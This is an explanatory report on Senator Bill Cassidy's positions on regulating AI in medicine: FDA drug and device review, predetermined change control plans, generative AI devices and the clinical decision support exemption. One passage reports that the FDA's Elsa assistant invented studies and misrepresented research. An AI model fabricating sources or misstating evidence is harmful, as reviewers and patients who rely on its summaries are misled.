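# Bill Cassidy on artificial intelligence in health care and FDA oversight

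## Who Cassidy is, what the FDA reviews, and his rule for regulating AI

Bill Cassidy is a physician and Republican senator from Louisiana. He chairs the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee), which writes the laws governing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices in the United States. Since 2023 he has argued that Congress should regulate artificial intelligence mainly through existing agencies and laws, and change them only where they do not fit AI. He set out his views on AI in medicine in two HELP Committee publications, the white paper *Exploring Congress' Framework for the Future of AI* (September 6, 2023) and a report on reforming the FDA, *Patients and Families First* (February 17, 2026).

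Cassidy practiced medicine for more than 25 years, treating poor and uninsured patients, according to his speech, which the committee published as *Chairman Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on Members' Legislative Efforts*. In 2023 he was the committee's ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party, who can publish papers and question witnesses but does not set the agenda. He became chair in 2025, when Republicans took the majority.

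He will lose the post when his Senate term ends on January 3, 2027. On May 16, 2026, he finished third in Louisiana's Republican primary, behind Representative Julia Letlow and the state treasurer, John Fleming. President Trump had recruited Letlow and urged voters to defeat Cassidy because he voted to convict Trump after the January 6 attack on the Capitol, as Gringlas (2026) reported in *Louisiana senator who voted to convict Trump loses Republican primary*. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will choose the committee's next chair.

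### How the FDA reviews drugs and devices

A company that wants to test a new drug in people must first file an investigational new drug (IND) application, which includes its laboratory and animal data. FDA reviewers have 30 days to examine it, according to the 2026 FDA report. If they find an unreasonable risk of injury, or a deficient application, they can impose a clinical hold, which keeps a trial from starting or stops one already running. They must give the company a written justification within 30 days. Trials have traditionally run in three phases, from small safety studies to large comparisons that measure whether the drug works. The company then applies for approval, and the FDA decides whether the evidence shows the drug to be safe and effective for its stated use. This process doesn't require a company to get the FDA's permission for the earlier work of finding a promising molecule,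 whether or not it uses AI.

For devices, the amount of scrutiny depends on risk, under a system that Congress created in 1976. Low-risk products such as bandages (Class I) mostly go on sale without premarket review, the FDA's examination of a product before sale. Other devices take one of these routes:

| Route | Devices it covers | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk (Class II), with a similar device already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one |
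| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, under controls suited to that type of device |
| Premarket approval | High risk (Class III) | Safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials of the device itself |

According to the 2026 FDA report, about 99 percent of devices go through the 510(k) pathway, but that figure can only refer to devices the FDA reviews.

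All of this applies only to products that meet the legal definition of a medical device, which can include software on its own. The maker must intend the product to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software for clinicians from the definition.

The FDA has had three leaders in 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May after public clashes with lawmakers, drug companies and the president, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). Kyle Diamantas then served as acting commissioner, and his resignation was effective December 4, according to Bascom and Cooper's *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026). Trump nominated Heidi Overton for the permanent job in August, but the White House withdrew her nomination in November. On November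 30, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. Brenner is a preventive medicine physician who was once chief medical officer for in vitro diagnostics in the FDA's device center. In *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, Bettelheim (2026) saw little chance of the Senate confirming a permanent commissioner before Trump's term ends.

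### The two documents and what became of them

The 2023 white paper is a request for comment on AI in health care, education, and work. Cassidy gave the public sixteen days, until September 22, to reply by email. Much of the paper's language on devices is tentative, as in the statement that Congress "may need to consider" targeted updates to the law. The paper ends with lists of questions, sixteen of them on health care.

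Eight of these are about medical innovation. Cassidy asked what changes Congress should make to the frameworks for drugs and for devices, how the FDA could use AI to review applications and find the experts it needs, and what might happen if the United States regulates AI while other countries do not. The other eight are about ethics and patient protection. He asked about standards of clinical validity, bias, privacy, wrongful denial of care, and respect for human life "from conception to natural death". He also asked who should decide which applications of AI are safe and who should be liable for unsafe ones. He named some candidates for liability but did not choose among them.

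By February 2026 Cassidy was chair, and he had moved from questions to recommendations. The 2026 FDA report draws on input from patient advocates, researchers, manufacturers and the FDA, and makes 15 recommendations to Congress and the agency. It is not a bill either, and several of the recommendations are only to "consider" a change. Most concern drugs, biologics and food. Only one mentions AI, recommending that the FDA work more closely with other health agencies so that AI standards do not conflict, and expand outside fellowships to bring in talent. Another is for Congress to consider new or altered review pathways for software. A third is for Congress to hold the FDA to the Cures Act in its guidance on clinical decision support, the software that gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a patient. The committee's press release, *Chairman Cassidy Releases Landmark Report to Modernize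 FDA, Deliver Lifesaving, Affordable Treatments*, also promoted the use of AI in the FDA's own reviews. The body of the report mentions that idea briefly, but the 15 recommendations do not include it.

It was unclear whether the agency would welcome the plan. Cassidy had cast a key vote to confirm Kennedy, then criticized his purge of a federal vaccine advisory board. Cassidy's office did not answer when the news outlet NOTUS asked whether anyone at HHS supported the ideas, according to the outlet's article *Bill Cassidy Releases His Own Plan to Overhaul the FDA*.

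There is no sign that any of the report's AI proposals became bill text. In July 2026 the HELP Committee sent 13 health bills to the Senate floor, and *Hospital transparency and insulin price cap bills advance to Senate floor* (Etzel, 2026) led with hospital prices and insulin. The more likely vehicle for the AI proposals is the renewal of FDA user fees, which drug and device companies pay to help fund reviews. Congress must pass it by September 30, 2027 to keep the programs running, and lawmakers often attach other FDA changes to it.

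AI appears in the draft agreements the FDA negotiated with industry for fiscal years 2028 to 2032. Brossi, Werner and Klock (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, found a commitment on AI-enabled technology in the draft device agreement. In a fact sheet on the same deal, the FDA promised to invest more in its Digital Health Center of Excellence to keep pace with AI devices. In *FDA Takes The Next Step In The PDUFA VIII Process*, the trade group AZBio listed AI in regulatory workflows among the main themes on the drug side. According to FDA minutes, participants in one meeting on the drug fees asked whether the agency would publish its assessments of AI's efficiency.

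No public source links these commitments to Cassidy. The drug agreement took more than a year to negotiate, according to the law firm Akin in *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (August 2026), so the talks began months before his report came out. Some aims still overlap. Cassidy wanted more early trials in the United States and proposed a pilot in which some could start once the FDA was notified. The draft drug agreement would halve application fees for companies that start phase 1 trials in the country. The FDA must send Congress the final agreements by January 15, 2027, according to Akin for drugs and MedTech Dive for devices. Cassidy will have left the Senate twelve days earlier. A senior FDA official expects the midterm results to make little difference to the renewal, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported in *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm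 shakeup*.

### Existing frameworks first

Cassidy's rule for regulating AI, set out in the opening pages of the 2023 white paper, starts from the claim that the risks of AI depend on how people use it. An error in a program that reads X-rays can kill a patient, while an error in one that schedules operating rooms mostly wastes time. Cassidy compared AI with ordinary software: "there is no federal department of software, nor should there be". Regulators deal with software where it operates, in power plants, airplanes or X-ray machines. The analogy is weaker for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, than for a product built for one job, because the model can answer questions on almost anything. If such a model tends to state falsehoods with confidence, that fault will be present in every setting where people use it.

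Cassidy then claimed that existing law could cover most of those uses, but his own survey gave this mixed support. He thought drug law was generally ready for AI and device law less so, and he noted that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not always protect data that developers collect through third-party apps. His claim is therefore better supported as advice on where Congress should look first than as a finding that current law is adequate.

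Cassidy argues against a broad new law on the grounds that all-encompassing rules risk making today's leading companies the permanent leaders and limiting the problems that newcomers could use AI to solve. He offered no evidence for this, though large companies can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more sales. But the same reasoning applies to regulation by sector. In the 2026 FDA report, Cassidy wrote that the FDA's unpredictable reviews are a particular problem for small and medium-sized companies. Whether a rule protects incumbents may depend more on its cost and clarity than on how many industries it covers.

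Cassidy concluded from these claims that Congress should modernize a framework, or create a new one, only if current frameworks cannot accommodate AI. That puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a new law. He did not say whether a documented injury, a product that no agency has the authority to review, or long delays alone would meet that burden.

He applied the rule to Europe in April 2024, in remarks to the Medical Device Manufacturers Association. He suggested that the European Union's AI Act was less than optimal because it spans every sector of the economy, as McCarty (2024) reported in *Cassidy sees risk of hurried US legislation for AI*. He also warned that some senators wanted to legislate without considering how little expertise Congress has, and that a hasty law could create more problems than it solved. The Act as adopted in 2024 does, however, impose heavier duties on uses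 that its drafters considered riskier, which is close to Cassidy's own starting point. The main difference is that it also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, however their customers use them.

In October 2025 Cassidy chaired a hearing on AI's effects on families and workers. In *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI's Impact on American Families*, he repeated his earlier view that a "one-size-fits-all approach will not work" but added that "something is needed." He had just described chatbot harms to minors and a letter that he and Senator Josh Hawley had sent to developers asking for stronger safeguards. He called for protection of privacy, children, families and workers and promised to seek bipartisan solutions, but did not say what measures were needed. His emphasis had changed since 2023, when he told Congress to be just as mindful of the risks of new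 regulation as of the risks of AI. Chatbots had now led him to concede that existing safeguards fell short.

### A chatbot that no one sells as a medical product

Suppose someone describes chest pain to a general-purpose chatbot, and it replies that the cause is probably indigestion. If a company marketed the same software for diagnosing chest pain, it would meet the definition of a medical device, and the FDA could require review before sale. A company that offers a general assistant and warns users not to rely on it for medical advice has a good argument that it does not intend the software for medical use. The company might still lose that argument, because the FDA can consider other evidence of intent besides the disclaimer. But a user's question about chest pain does not by itself make the chatbot a device.

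This is a hard case for Cassidy's rule. If risk depends on use, the person with chest pain faces much the same risk from either product, yet the law meant to govern that use depends on what the maker intends. Other laws still apply to the general chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and an injured user can sue, but neither kind of law requires anyone to check the medical answers before the public receives them.

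Cassidy recognized part of the difficulty in his 2023 white paper, which lists among the "foundational challenges" for the FDA that AI products face different degrees of scrutiny depending on whether they meet the device definition, fall under a statutory exception, or benefit from the agency's decision not to enforce its rules. The paper also reports that patient-facing chatbots at one health system cut emergency department visits by 5 percent and saved $1 million, which is a reason for caution about restricting them. By his own rule, a use that existing law cannot reach is grounds for changing the law, but he proposed no such change in the white paper or in his 2026 FDA report. In the 2026 report, he described generative AI, which produces new text or images and may answer the same question differently each time, as the greatest opportunity for technology to improve care, and he criticized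 the FDA's principles for not yet addressing it. But he was discussing medical devices, and the new software pathways he recommended would not cover products outside the device definition.

No prominent critic is known to have raised the chatbot case with Cassidy directly. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has made a related objection about AI models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. He argued that Congress should write a specific framework for these models rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated, and three experts backed the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. A hospital clinician can catch a model's mistake, but a person alone with a consumer chatbot has no such protection, so the argument for filling the regulatory gap is, if anything, stronger for chatbots.

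Other lawyers doubt that the FDA is the right body to fill it. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports questions about the agency's authority over AI that can perform a doctor's duties. Some Democrats prefer laws that apply across sectors. One House member has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

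In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which Reuter (2026) covered in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*. The closest thing to a reply comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supported judging such products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. It added that the FDA should not use the word "device" for software outside the statutory definition. This is a sound point about the limits of the agency's power, but it doesn't address whether Congress chose the right definition.

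Cassidy could accept Gottlieb's plan without giving up his rule, because the plan is a targeted framework for a use that existing law fits badly. It would be harder for him to accept bringing general-purpose chatbots under the device definition, because in 2026 he was arguing that the FDA had already claimed too much authority over software for clinicians.

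## Drugs, changing devices and the FDA's own use of AI

In the 2023 white paper, Cassidy called the FDA's framework for testing new drugs "generally well-suited" to AI, but wrote that the framework for devices was not designed for AI that evolves. He did not explain the contrast at length, though it makes sense given what the FDA examines. A drug is the same molecule whether a chemist or a computer program chose it, and the company must test it either way, but when a device contains AI, faults in the model can affect the patient.

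### AI in drug development

Cassidy cited a McKinsey estimate that finding a promising molecule and preparing it for trials takes up to 26 months. AI can predict which molecules are worth testing, or design new ones. He pointed to a May 2023 article by Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug center, as a sign that the agency was coping. She wrote that more than 100 drug applications in 2021 had AI components. For the benefits, he cited a 2022 Morgan Stanley estimate that even modest improvements could produce 50 additional therapies over a decade, and an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that AI could save almost $54 billion a year in development costs.

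Cavazzoni's count shows that companies were using AI in their applications, but not how well reviewers checked it. The other two figures are forecasts. Russ Altman, a Stanford physician and researcher, gave Cassidy's committee a more modest account in October 2025. He testified in *AI's Potential to Deliver Better Patient Care and Accelerate Drug Discovery* (Altman, 2025) that most drug companies already use AI somewhere in their work, and that the useful question is whether it speeds up that work, not whether it has discovered a drug by itself.

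In the 2026 FDA report, Cassidy argued against new rules for AI in early drug research because existing drug law is strong. He wrote that IND review "already ensures that drugs are safe for testing in people", so further requirements would probably duplicate it. This argument is persuasive for drug discovery. If a program picks a molecule because of a mistaken theory of the disease, the molecule will most likely fail in the laboratory or in trials, and the company will lose money. Making the company validate the program first would protect few patients.

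Cassidy's argument against pre-IND requirements is weaker when AI produces the safety evidence itself. He welcomed the FDA's April 2025 plan to reduce animal testing and asked the agency to treat alternatives, which include computational models, more consistently. If a company uses an AI model instead of an animal study to predict whether a compound will damage the liver, the FDA's reviewers need to know what data the company trained the model on and how often it has been wrong about similar compounds. A rule requiring that information would not duplicate IND review, because reviewers need it to do the review. Cassidy wrote that the FDA should focus on AI outputs that directly inform submissions, which could allow such a rule, but he did not reconcile this with his objection to pre-IND requirements.

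Cassidy proposes a notification pilot for early trials, modeled on Australia's system, in which ethics committees review most such trials. He also wants the FDA to be more judicious with clinical holds. Both changes might bring trials back to the United States, but they would also weaken the review he relies on to catch a bad prediction.

IND review also does not validate AI that a company uses later, during the trial. If software that measures tumors on scans consistently underestimated their size after treatment, the patients in the trial might come to no harm, but the FDA could approve a cancer drug that does not work. Altman told the committee that AI will generate new types of evidence on safety and efficacy, and that the FDA needs the expertise to assess that evidence.

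The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug submissions makes roughly the same distinction as Cassidy. It covers AI that produces information meant to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used in drug discovery. The company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is credible. The tumor software would need much stronger evidence if it alone measured the trial's main outcome than if radiologists also read every scan.

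The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy found a gap in that scheme. RAPS reported that the institute commented that the FDA's examples concerned risk to patients rather than risk to the information behind a regulatory decision, which is the kind the tumor software poses. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* that experts at a legal conference in December 2025 also wanted the FDA to clarify its approach to AI that helps develop or manufacture a product but is not part of it. Two months later, Cassidy asked for broadly applicable guidance on AI, without mentioning the draft, because review teams differ in how well they know AI and how they regulate it.

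### AI and outside experts in FDA reviews

Cassidy argued that using AI inside the FDA could speed up reviews and free experts for the work that matters most to public health. He also wanted the FDA and the National Institutes of Health to be early customers for new AI research tools. He didn't expect AI to replace expertise, and wrote in 2023 that the FDA would need more computer scientists, biostatisticians and biomedical engineers as companies used AI to design drugs. The agency has long struggled to recruit and keep such people, so he suggested that Congress find ways for it to draw on outside experts. His 2026 recommendation for more external fellowships follows from that suggestion.

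Altman testified that he helps lead an FDA-supported research center where his group has built AI tools for drug review with the agency's scientists. Such partnerships give the FDA skills it may not be able to hire, but some of the best-qualified outsiders will have ties to companies whose products the agency reviews. Cassidy did not say how the agency should handle those conflicts of interest.

The FDA's best-known internal tool is Elsa, a generative AI assistant introduced in June 2025 to help employees read, write and summarize documents. Commissioner Makary said it launched ahead of schedule after a successful pilot, according to Citeline's *AdvaMed Unveils Its First 'AI Roadmap'*. In July 2025, CNN reported that current and former FDA officials had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent research. Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that employees did not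 have to use Elsa. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other large language models, could make things up.

Voluntary use limits the damage, but it doesn't show that the tool saves time. A reviewer can catch an invented study by looking it up. Noticing that a summary has left out a side effect is harder, because the reviewer would have to read the original document, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Cassidy's argument is therefore stronger for tasks whose answers are quick to check, such as finding a table in a long application. His 2026 report did not ask the FDA to measure or publish its tools' error rates.

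### Devices that change after review

Cassidy pressed the FDA on AI devices well before the white paper. On February 10, 2021, he wrote to Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, about the agency's month-old action plan for AI software. He praised the plan but asked for more details, including a timetable for guidance, according to Medtech Insight's *GOP Senator Wants Time Frame And Other Details*.

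He was right to ask about timing. Akin Gump's *FDA Releases Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Enabled Software* (2021) noted that the FDA had promised draft guidance that year on predetermined change control plans. These plans, which the FDA authorizes along with a device, list changes the manufacturer may later make without a new submission. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them in December 2022. The draft guidance did not appear until 2023, and the FDA (2024) announced the final version on December 4, 2024.

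By 2023 Cassidy had identified two problems with device law. One was the uneven premarket review of similar AI products. In 2024, for example, the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personalized wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not require a premarket submission, MedTech Dive reported. Software that told the same users how to adjust their insulin would be regulated differently. That difference is reasonable if the wellness recommendations carry less risk, so uneven review is a fault only when a product's legal category doesn't match its risk.

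The other problem is that the FDA reviews a specific product at one moment, while AI products can improve over time. Suppose a company makes software that reads chest X-rays and flags collapsed lungs. The company tests it on 1,000 scans, 50 of which show the condition. The software finds 45 of the 50 and raises 95 false alarms among the other 950, and the FDA clears that version. A year later the company retrains the software on new scans from portable X-ray machines, which the first training set lacked.

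Without a change plan, the maker must decide whether retraining could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the maker files a new submission, and hospitals keep using the old version until the FDA clears the new one. This delay gives the maker a reason to save up improvements or skip them.

With a plan, the maker describes the retraining in its original submission, along with the data it will use, the tests it will run and the results a new version must achieve. Suppose the plan requires the software to find at least 45 of 50 collapsed lungs in a fresh test set of the same size, with no more than 110 false alarms. The retrained version finds 48 but raises 133 false alarms, so the maker cannot release it under the plan. If more work cuts the false alarms to 100 and the software still finds all 48, the maker can release it without returning to the FDA. A version that also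 detects broken ribs would need a new submission, because the plan did not cover them.

The maker must carry out the changes exactly as planned, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA does not review each update before release, so it relies on the maker to test its updates honestly. The agency tried change plans before Congress authorized them. Caption Health, whose software guides users through heart ultrasounds, used one with the device that the FDA authorized in February 2020, MedTech Dive reported.

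Cassidy grew more positive about these plans over time. In 2023 he grouped them with other FDA efforts that had raised "more questions" about how the agency would treat AI devices. In 2026 he wrote that they had tremendous potential to get the best-performing products to patients quickly, and that developers were eager for the FDA to embrace them fully. The final guidance was more than a year old by then, but he cited only guiding principles from 2023 and did not say what the agency was still doing wrong.

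### Certifying the developer

The FDA has also tried reviewing software companies instead of each of their products. In a precertification pilot that began in 2017, it examined how companies developed, validated, updated and secured their software. Certified companies would get more freedom to launch products without a full review of each.

The pilot ended in 2022 with what Cassidy called mixed results. In its own assessment, the FDA blamed a lack of statutory authority. Companies had little incentive to take part because they could not tell whether the program would last. The agency also concluded that it needed to improve its review of software.

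A new law could have given the FDA the authority it needed for precertification, but certifying a company would not show whether it had trained a particular model on the wrong scans, which can happen even with excellent engineering practices. The change plan for the X-ray software is a better safeguard because the maker's freedom to change the product depends on that product's measured results. Cassidy warned that a growing number of software updates could overwhelm the FDA. This was one of his reasons for recommending new or altered review pathways, but he did not ask Congress to revive precertification.

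### Generative AI and the August 2026 discussion paper

In 2026 Cassidy called the FDA's action plan, which he had praised in his 2021 letter, "already outdated". His main complaint was that the agency's principles dealt almost entirely with predictive AI, not generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) mostly supports him, finding that the FDA's earlier efforts had largely focused on predictive or adaptive systems. The FDA still had no policy on generative AI devices, although its digital health advisory committee had discussed them for two days in November 2024, MedTech Dive reported, and FDA staff had written a discussion paper on them.

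Generative AI is harder to test because its outputs vary, but developers can often reduce the variation. The bigger difficulty is that users can ask almost anything and the response can be worded in almost any way.

The number of AI devices has grown quickly. According to the 2023 white paper, the FDA authorized a record 115 in 2021 and 91 in 2022. An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the total for all years had passed 1,500 by September 2026 and that none of those devices used generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, disagrees. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), which it published, points to UpDoc, a product with a large language model that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics also describes UpDoc as a conversational layer over a fixed protocol. HHS may not count it as generative because the language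 model does not make the medical decisions.

Cassidy also wanted the FDA to be able to move AI devices to a higher or lower risk class as developers refine them and test them in the real world. The FDA can already reclassify a whole type of device when new evidence appears. Moving a single product based on its own record would be a larger change. Cassidy did not say which he meant, or how much evidence a move would require.

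The FDA released its discussion paper on August 18, 2026, six months after Cassidy's report. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low under the paper's proposed rating of independence and potential harm, according to Innolitics. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain would rank high, even if it included a line telling the user to talk to a doctor.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering testing these products somewhat as medicine tests doctors. A device would first undergo standardized tests of its clinical knowledge, safety behavior and communication. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device in a hospital without letting its outputs affect care. Only some devices would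 need a prospective clinical study.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a premarket study captures only one version of a product and that monitoring catches failures no one could have predicted. But monitoring finds many of those failures only after they have affected patients, so this approach suits products whose mistakes are minor or easy to reverse. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will do this. The agency's guidance has allowed a similar tradeoff for other devices, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

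According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to test specific tasks rather than general "competency", and not to let the risk ratings become a new classification system. It warned that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around the categories instead of the actual risk. It also opposed treating products for patients as riskier by default. The FDA is considering whether they are riskier, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. Both views lead to the same result for someone at home with chest pain, who has no clinician to check the advice.

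Groups representing doctors and hospitals argue that developers should be responsible for how these devices perform because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Hospital Association has suggested that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance, 24x7 reported.

### Can a plan cover a generative model?

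AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, thinks change plans can be adapted for generative devices. Its *AI Principles* (2024) proposes that the FDA set guardrails when it authorizes such a device and let the maker modify it within them. AdvaMed considers the agency's existing powers sufficient. The American College of Radiology disagrees and wants updated pathways, according to Al-Faruque's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (2025).

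Suppose the maker of the X-ray software replaces it with a generative model that drafts the whole radiology report. This is realistic, because the FDA has given breakthrough designation, a status for promising devices, to such features from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners. Suppose also that the maker builds its product on another company's model, which that company then updates. The maker did not plan the change and may not know what it involved. The new version might describe collapsed lungs more accurately but fail to mention a small tumor, or compare the scan with an earlier one that does not exist. The original plan would catch neither error, because it only sets limits on missed cases and false alarms for one condition. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as accepting that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too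 large for such testing to be practical".

The discussion paper suggests that the maker could get around this by repeating, after a change, the tests the device passed before authorization. One option is a change plan that specifies the tests in advance, so the maker would not have to predict every change. For this to work, the maker must be able to keep the old model running until the new one passes, which requires its supplier's cooperation. The tests must also resemble real use. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its scores.

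A change plan could therefore work for a generative device that has a narrow task and a model whose version the maker controls. It is much less convincing for an assistant that answers any medical question, because passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence of how it will answer other questions. The FDA has also suggested that model developers could give it confidential files about their systems, which device makers could then reference. The files would help reviewers, but submitting them would be voluntary.

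It is unclear whether the FDA could do all this under current law, and *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* expressly leaves that question open. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes but the controls after sale may need new authority. If so, an FDA program without a new law could face the same problem as the precertification pilot. Congress could supply the missing powers if it followed Cassidy's recommendation to consider new software pathways, though he did not specify any powers.

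## Clinical decision support: which software the FDA may regulate

Cassidy's sharpest dispute with the FDA is about clinical decision support software, which hospitals usually run inside their electronic health records. A program might warn a doctor that two drugs interact, or predict that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Cassidy argues that Congress exempted much of this software from device regulation in 2016, and that the FDA brought it back under regulation in 2022 without authority.

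### The Cures Act exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act keeps software outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, which appear in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
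2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives the professional recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

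None of the criteria requires the software to be accurate. Software that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, however well it explains its results. The fourth is harder to apply. If a program suggests a blood pressure drug and shows the guideline it followed and the readings it used, the doctor can check whether the guideline fits the patient. The doctor can't do this if the program shows only a score from a secret formula.

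Software that meets all four criteria can still lose the exemption. To remove it, the secretary of HHS must find that the software's use would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publish a proposed order with the evidence, and give the public at least 30 days to comment before making the order final. The secretary must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, and whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its advice. The law also preserves the FDA's power over software risky enough for Class III.

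The exemption was therefore limited from the start. Three weeks after the president signed the law, Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017) concluded that the FDA could still regulate many decision support functions.

### How the FDA narrowed the exemption

The FDA issued its final guidance on September 28, 2022, three years after a draft. Guidance describes which products the agency expects to regulate, but it does not bind companies. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) found that the agency's new interpretation included conditions that the statute does not state explicitly.

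One condition was that software had to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to invent options even when there was a single best one under clinical guidelines. The FDA also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic result, not a recommendation. It excluded software for urgent decisions as well, reasoning that a clinician would not have time to review the basis for the advice.

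The statute mentions neither a list nor urgency, but the FDA has a better argument on urgency. The fourth criterion requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and that takes time. Nothing in the third criterion suggests that software must offer more than one option for its output to count as a recommendation.

In December 2024, seven House members led by a Republican and a Democrat told the FDA that its demand for multiple recommendations seemed to make much of the decision support software in use ineligible, Fox reported in *Lawmakers ask CDRH to revisit its CDS guidance*.

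Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, made a broader criticism, covered by Craven (2025) in *Gottlieb*. He argued that the FDA should look at how software presents its analysis, not at how clinicians might use it. He would not require premarket review for tools that add to the information clinicians have and do not make autonomous diagnoses or treatment decisions. He warned that adding AI to an electronic health record could turn the entire record into a device. That is unlikely, since the statute bars the FDA from regulating a product's exempt functions as devices merely because it also has non-exempt ones. His warning that the guidance had limited what AI tools could do is more plausible, because developers can avoid review by leaving features out.

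In contrast, Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, told Craven that he wants the FDA to oversee all AI tools used in delivering care, because so little is known about how AI interacts with clinicians' decisions.

### Cassidy's April 2024 letter

Cassidy criticized the guidance in an April 17, 2024 letter to Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, which the Senate HELP Committee (2024) published. He had not criticized it in his 2023 white paper. His premise was that Congress had exempted decision support software as long as it "supplements and does not direct" a provider's care. This is a loose summary of the law, because software that analyzes a heart tracing is still a device even if it only supplements a cardiologist's judgment.

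He then argued that the FDA had expanded its authority without showing that these tools were reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA must show this before it can regulate software that meets all four criteria and is otherwise exempt. The agency's position was that the software in question failed at least one criterion, so Congress had never exempted it. Cassidy's argument therefore works only if the FDA misread the criteria.

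The statute gives him some support on that point. Before bringing exempt software back under regulation, the secretary must consider whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the software's output. If software for urgent decisions always failed the fourth criterion, the secretary would seldom need to consider this. The FDA could answer that the same power covers other software, such as patient records and displays of laboratory results, for which Congress set no such criterion.

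Cassidy also objected that the FDA had made the change through guidance instead of formal rulemaking, which he said denied the public a chance to comment. But the FDA had opened the 2019 draft to comment, and Cassidy mentioned that draft in his first question to Califf. His complaint is fairer if he meant that the public had no chance to comment on the stricter conditions the FDA added after that draft.

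Finally, he assumed that the burden would fall on small practices that had built their own tools and had never dealt with the FDA. He asked whether they would have to follow all the device rules and pay user fees. This concern is serious for a clinic that writes software to predict which patients will deteriorate, but less so for simpler tools. The current version of the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists preventive care reminders, drug interaction warnings and duplicate test alerts among the functions that can remain exempt.

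Cassidy gave Califf two weeks to answer eight questions. It is unclear whether the FDA replied, but it defended its position in the guidance. The FDA wrote that automation bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or to do nothing because the software did not prompt them. It added that the bias gets worse in urgent situations because clinicians have less time to consider other information. One of Cassidy's questions was what evidence the FDA had reviewed on automation bias, including any reports of harm to patients. The question was reasonable because the 2026 version of the guidance cites only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference, for the claim about urgency.

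### The Loper Bright letter

On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. For 40 years they had deferred to an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. Two days later, Cassidy asked Califf in another letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024) whether the FDA would review its activities one by one in light of the ruling.

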